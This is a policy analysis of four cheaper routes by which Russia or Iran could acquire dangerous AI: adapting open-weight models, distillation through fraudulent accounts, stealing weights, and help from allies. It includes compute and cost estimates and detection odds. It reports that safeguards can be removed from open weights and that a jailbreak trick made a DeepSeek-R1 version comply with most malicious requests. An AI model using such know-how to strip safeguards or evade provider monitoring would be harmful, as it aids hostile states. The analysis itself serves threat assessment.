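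Iran has tended to exaggerate its military AI. Before the war, commanders repeatedly advertised missiles, boats and drones with AI guidance. Recorded Future could not confirm that Iran used AI in its missiles, and no published examination of a downed Iranian drone between 28 February and 1 June identified any AI components. CSIS warns that Kronshtadt, a Russian drone maker, also claimed far more autonomy and swarming capability than it delivered.

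### Four cheaper routes

Secrecy is therefore irrelevant to whether Russia or Iran could train a frontier model. But they, like any other state, could get dangerous AI in cheaper ways.

| Route | Cost | Signals that mostly disappear | Signals that may remain | Level it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt an open-weight model | A few servers and a small team | Large chip purchases, buildings and power use | Papers, tenders, cyberattacks, wreckage | About that of the published model, perhaps higher on one task |
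| Distil a stronger model | Perhaps millions of dollars in model use, plus a base model | Much of the original research and training | Traffic on the owner's servers | Close to the original on chosen tasks |
| Steal a model's weights | A spying operation, then servers | All signs of training | Traces of the break-in | The same as the original on the day of the theft |
| Get help from an ally | Money or favours | Training in the receiving country | Contracts, deliveries, wreckage | Whatever the ally agrees to share |

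### Adapting a published model

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token. To train a model with 27 billion parameters on another billion tokens, a state would need

6 × 27 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 operations

A single server with eight H100s could do that in about 14 hours. Training Qwen3-Max took nearly 100,000 times as much compute. The largest open models need more memory, but one with 1.7 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on three such servers. A purchase that small would not show up in satellite images or customs databases.

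The state would also have to get past any safeguards that stop the model from helping with attacks. Anthropic points out that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and some models have weak ones to begin with. The American testing body CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its rules, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

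A small team could use an adapted model to attack poorly defended networks, guide drones or sort through surveillance footage. The model might also help with biological weapons. The team could not do much automated AI research, which takes far more chips, and a little extra training cannot turn a mediocre model into a frontier one.

China's planned export registration could eventually make its best new models harder for Russia and Iran to obtain, but it would not affect the models they have already downloaded.

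### Learning from a stronger model's answers

The House committee collected the accusations of distillation that American companies made in February 2026:

- OpenAI said that most of the unauthorised distillation it saw seemed to come from China, and occasionally from Russia.
- Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
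- Google reported a sharp rise in attempts to copy Gemini, not all of them Chinese. One used more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning.

Anthropic later put the number of exchanges for Alibaba alone at 151 million. If that figure is right, the campaigns had grown. The American companies are not neutral, but only they can see their own traffic.

Even the companies would find it hard to spot a single account. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might make, so a company has to notice that many accounts belong together. The committee describes a large market of resellers who pass on requests and hide their origin, including one wholesaler that handles more than $1 million worth of use a day.

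Distillation takes little money or computing power. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the answers would cost about $480,000 at an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on all of them would take less than three weeks on one eight-chip server.

However, 16 million exchanges would contain only about 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 450 times as many. Copied answers can improve a model's reasoning or programming, but there are too few of them to replace its initial training. Russia or Iran would have to start from a model someone else had published, and they could copy only the skills that the stronger model's safeguards didn't block.

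### Stealing the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities, including any its owner has decided not to release. The weights of a model with 1.7 trillion parameters would fit on an ordinary hard drive. If Russia stole such a model, the country's 1,100 H100e could run about 45 copies, each able to handle many requests at once. That would be plenty for a hacking agency, but far too little to compete with a leading company at AI research.

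Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government. The firm spent a year on the research and visited a large company's data centre with former special forces personnel. It concluded that security at the leading laboratories had improved somewhat but was still "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". A former OpenAI researcher told the firm about two weaknesses that could have allowed theft. Staff had reported one of them on an internal channel, but the company did not fix it for months. OpenAI replied that the claims seemed outdated.

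The study is more than a year old, and companies have had time to improve their defences. Perrigo also quotes CSIS analyst Greg Allen, who still saw a bad mismatch between Chinese intelligence services and those defences.

Gladstone AI learned of one case in which attackers had stolen intellectual property from an American AI data centre. It did not name the company or say that the attackers took any weights. According to the House committee, an American court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working for a Chinese start-up. Those files would help someone build a cluster, which is slower and more visible than running a stolen model.

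Of the four routes, theft is the most worrying for anyone who relies on detection. The thief skips training and has good reason to stay quiet so that the owner does not investigate. The owner is the most likely to notice the theft, but might also prefer not to announce it.

### Help from an ally

A recent case involving China and Iran shows that useful military help can require very little compute. In July 2025, researchers working with the Chinese company Chang Guang published *CGEarthEye* (2025). It describes a family of models, with 2.1 billion parameters in total, that learned to interpret satellite images from more than 15 million examples. Shilov (2026), in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, reports that training used 16 A800 chips. Together, these provide about five H100e of compute.

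Iran's Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for one of the company's satellites, according to Iranian military documents obtained by the Financial Times. *American chips, Iranian strikes*, by Stephen N R, says the newspaper linked the satellite to Iranian surveillance of American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. China's foreign ministry denied the story, but the United States imposed sanctions on Chang Guang in May 2026. The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) reports that nobody has shown that Iran used the AI model to choose its targets.

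Counting chips would not have revealed this project. Outsiders know about it because the researchers published a paper and someone leaked the Iranian documents. The paper was public before the war began, but its relevance to Iran was unclear until people learned who had bought the satellite.

Russia and Iran also help each other. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence examined an Iranian-designed drone that Russia had fired at Ukraine. It contained a small Nvidia computer and a thermal camera, which let it find a target without satellite navigation. Western news organisations have since reported that Russia is sending drone parts to Iran. Recorded Future thinks these may include AI versions but has seen no proof.

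Court cases can also reveal foreign suppliers. *Iranian-born engineer convicted in US of exporting technology to Iran* (Raymond, 2026) reports a July conviction over drone technology for a company that supplied the Revolutionary Guards.

China could do far more for Russia than it has. If Huawei sold Sberbank 1 per cent of this year's planned output, Sberbank would get 7,500 chips, equivalent to about 5,600 H100e at the conversion used earlier. That is five times Russia's starting point. China could also train a model for Russia in a Chinese data centre, where outsiders would mistake it for another Chinese training run. But Chinese companies are short of chips themselves, and chip factories already turn Russian customers away. Beijing would probably also hesitate to give another state's hackers a model they could use against China.

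### What outsiders could still detect

Outsiders would be most likely to notice a serious programme if it involved training a new frontier model. To train one, Russia would have to import many times more advanced chips than it is known to have. It would also need data centres to house them, and finding land for one 60-megawatt data centre in Moscow or St Petersburg can take three years.

The argument is weakest for a programme that adapts an existing model. In the earlier example, outsiders had a 30 per cent chance of noticing each of five signals, and so an 83 per cent chance of noticing at least one. If the signals from chips, buildings and electricity disappear, leaving a 5 per cent chance that an insider talks and a 30 per cent chance that somebody recognises the model's effects, the chance of noticing at least one signal falls to about 34 per cent. With the same rate of false alarms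 as before, finding nothing would lower an analyst's estimate of the chance that a programme exists from 10 per cent to only about 8 per cent.

For adapted models, though, a starting estimate of 10 per cent is too low. Any government with a few servers and competent programmers can produce one, and both Russia and Iran have already used foreign models. It is safer to assume that their security services have such models than to wait for evidence. We don't know what the services use them for or how well they work.

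People often argue that copied models matter less than they seem to, because a copy lags behind its source and defenders can use the same model or a better one. For software, this is a good argument. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By the time a state adapts an open-weight model with similar skills, developers may have already fixed the easiest flaws in such products.

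Many targets are less well maintained. Recorded Future cites researchers at the security company CloudSEK, who estimate that an attacker with AI could list in under five minutes accessible American industrial devices that have known default passwords. An old model is good enough to find these devices, and a better model won't help defenders until somebody changes the passwords.

The reply is also weaker for the other dangers. A country can't protect itself from an autonomous drone just by downloading the same software, and an Iranian protester gains nothing from having a copy of FindFace. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear, and vaccines and treatments take time to test and produce.

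It also does not cover a stolen model that its owner never released. The owner could use the model to look for weaknesses in other people's systems, but most of those people would not have the model and might not know that anyone else did.
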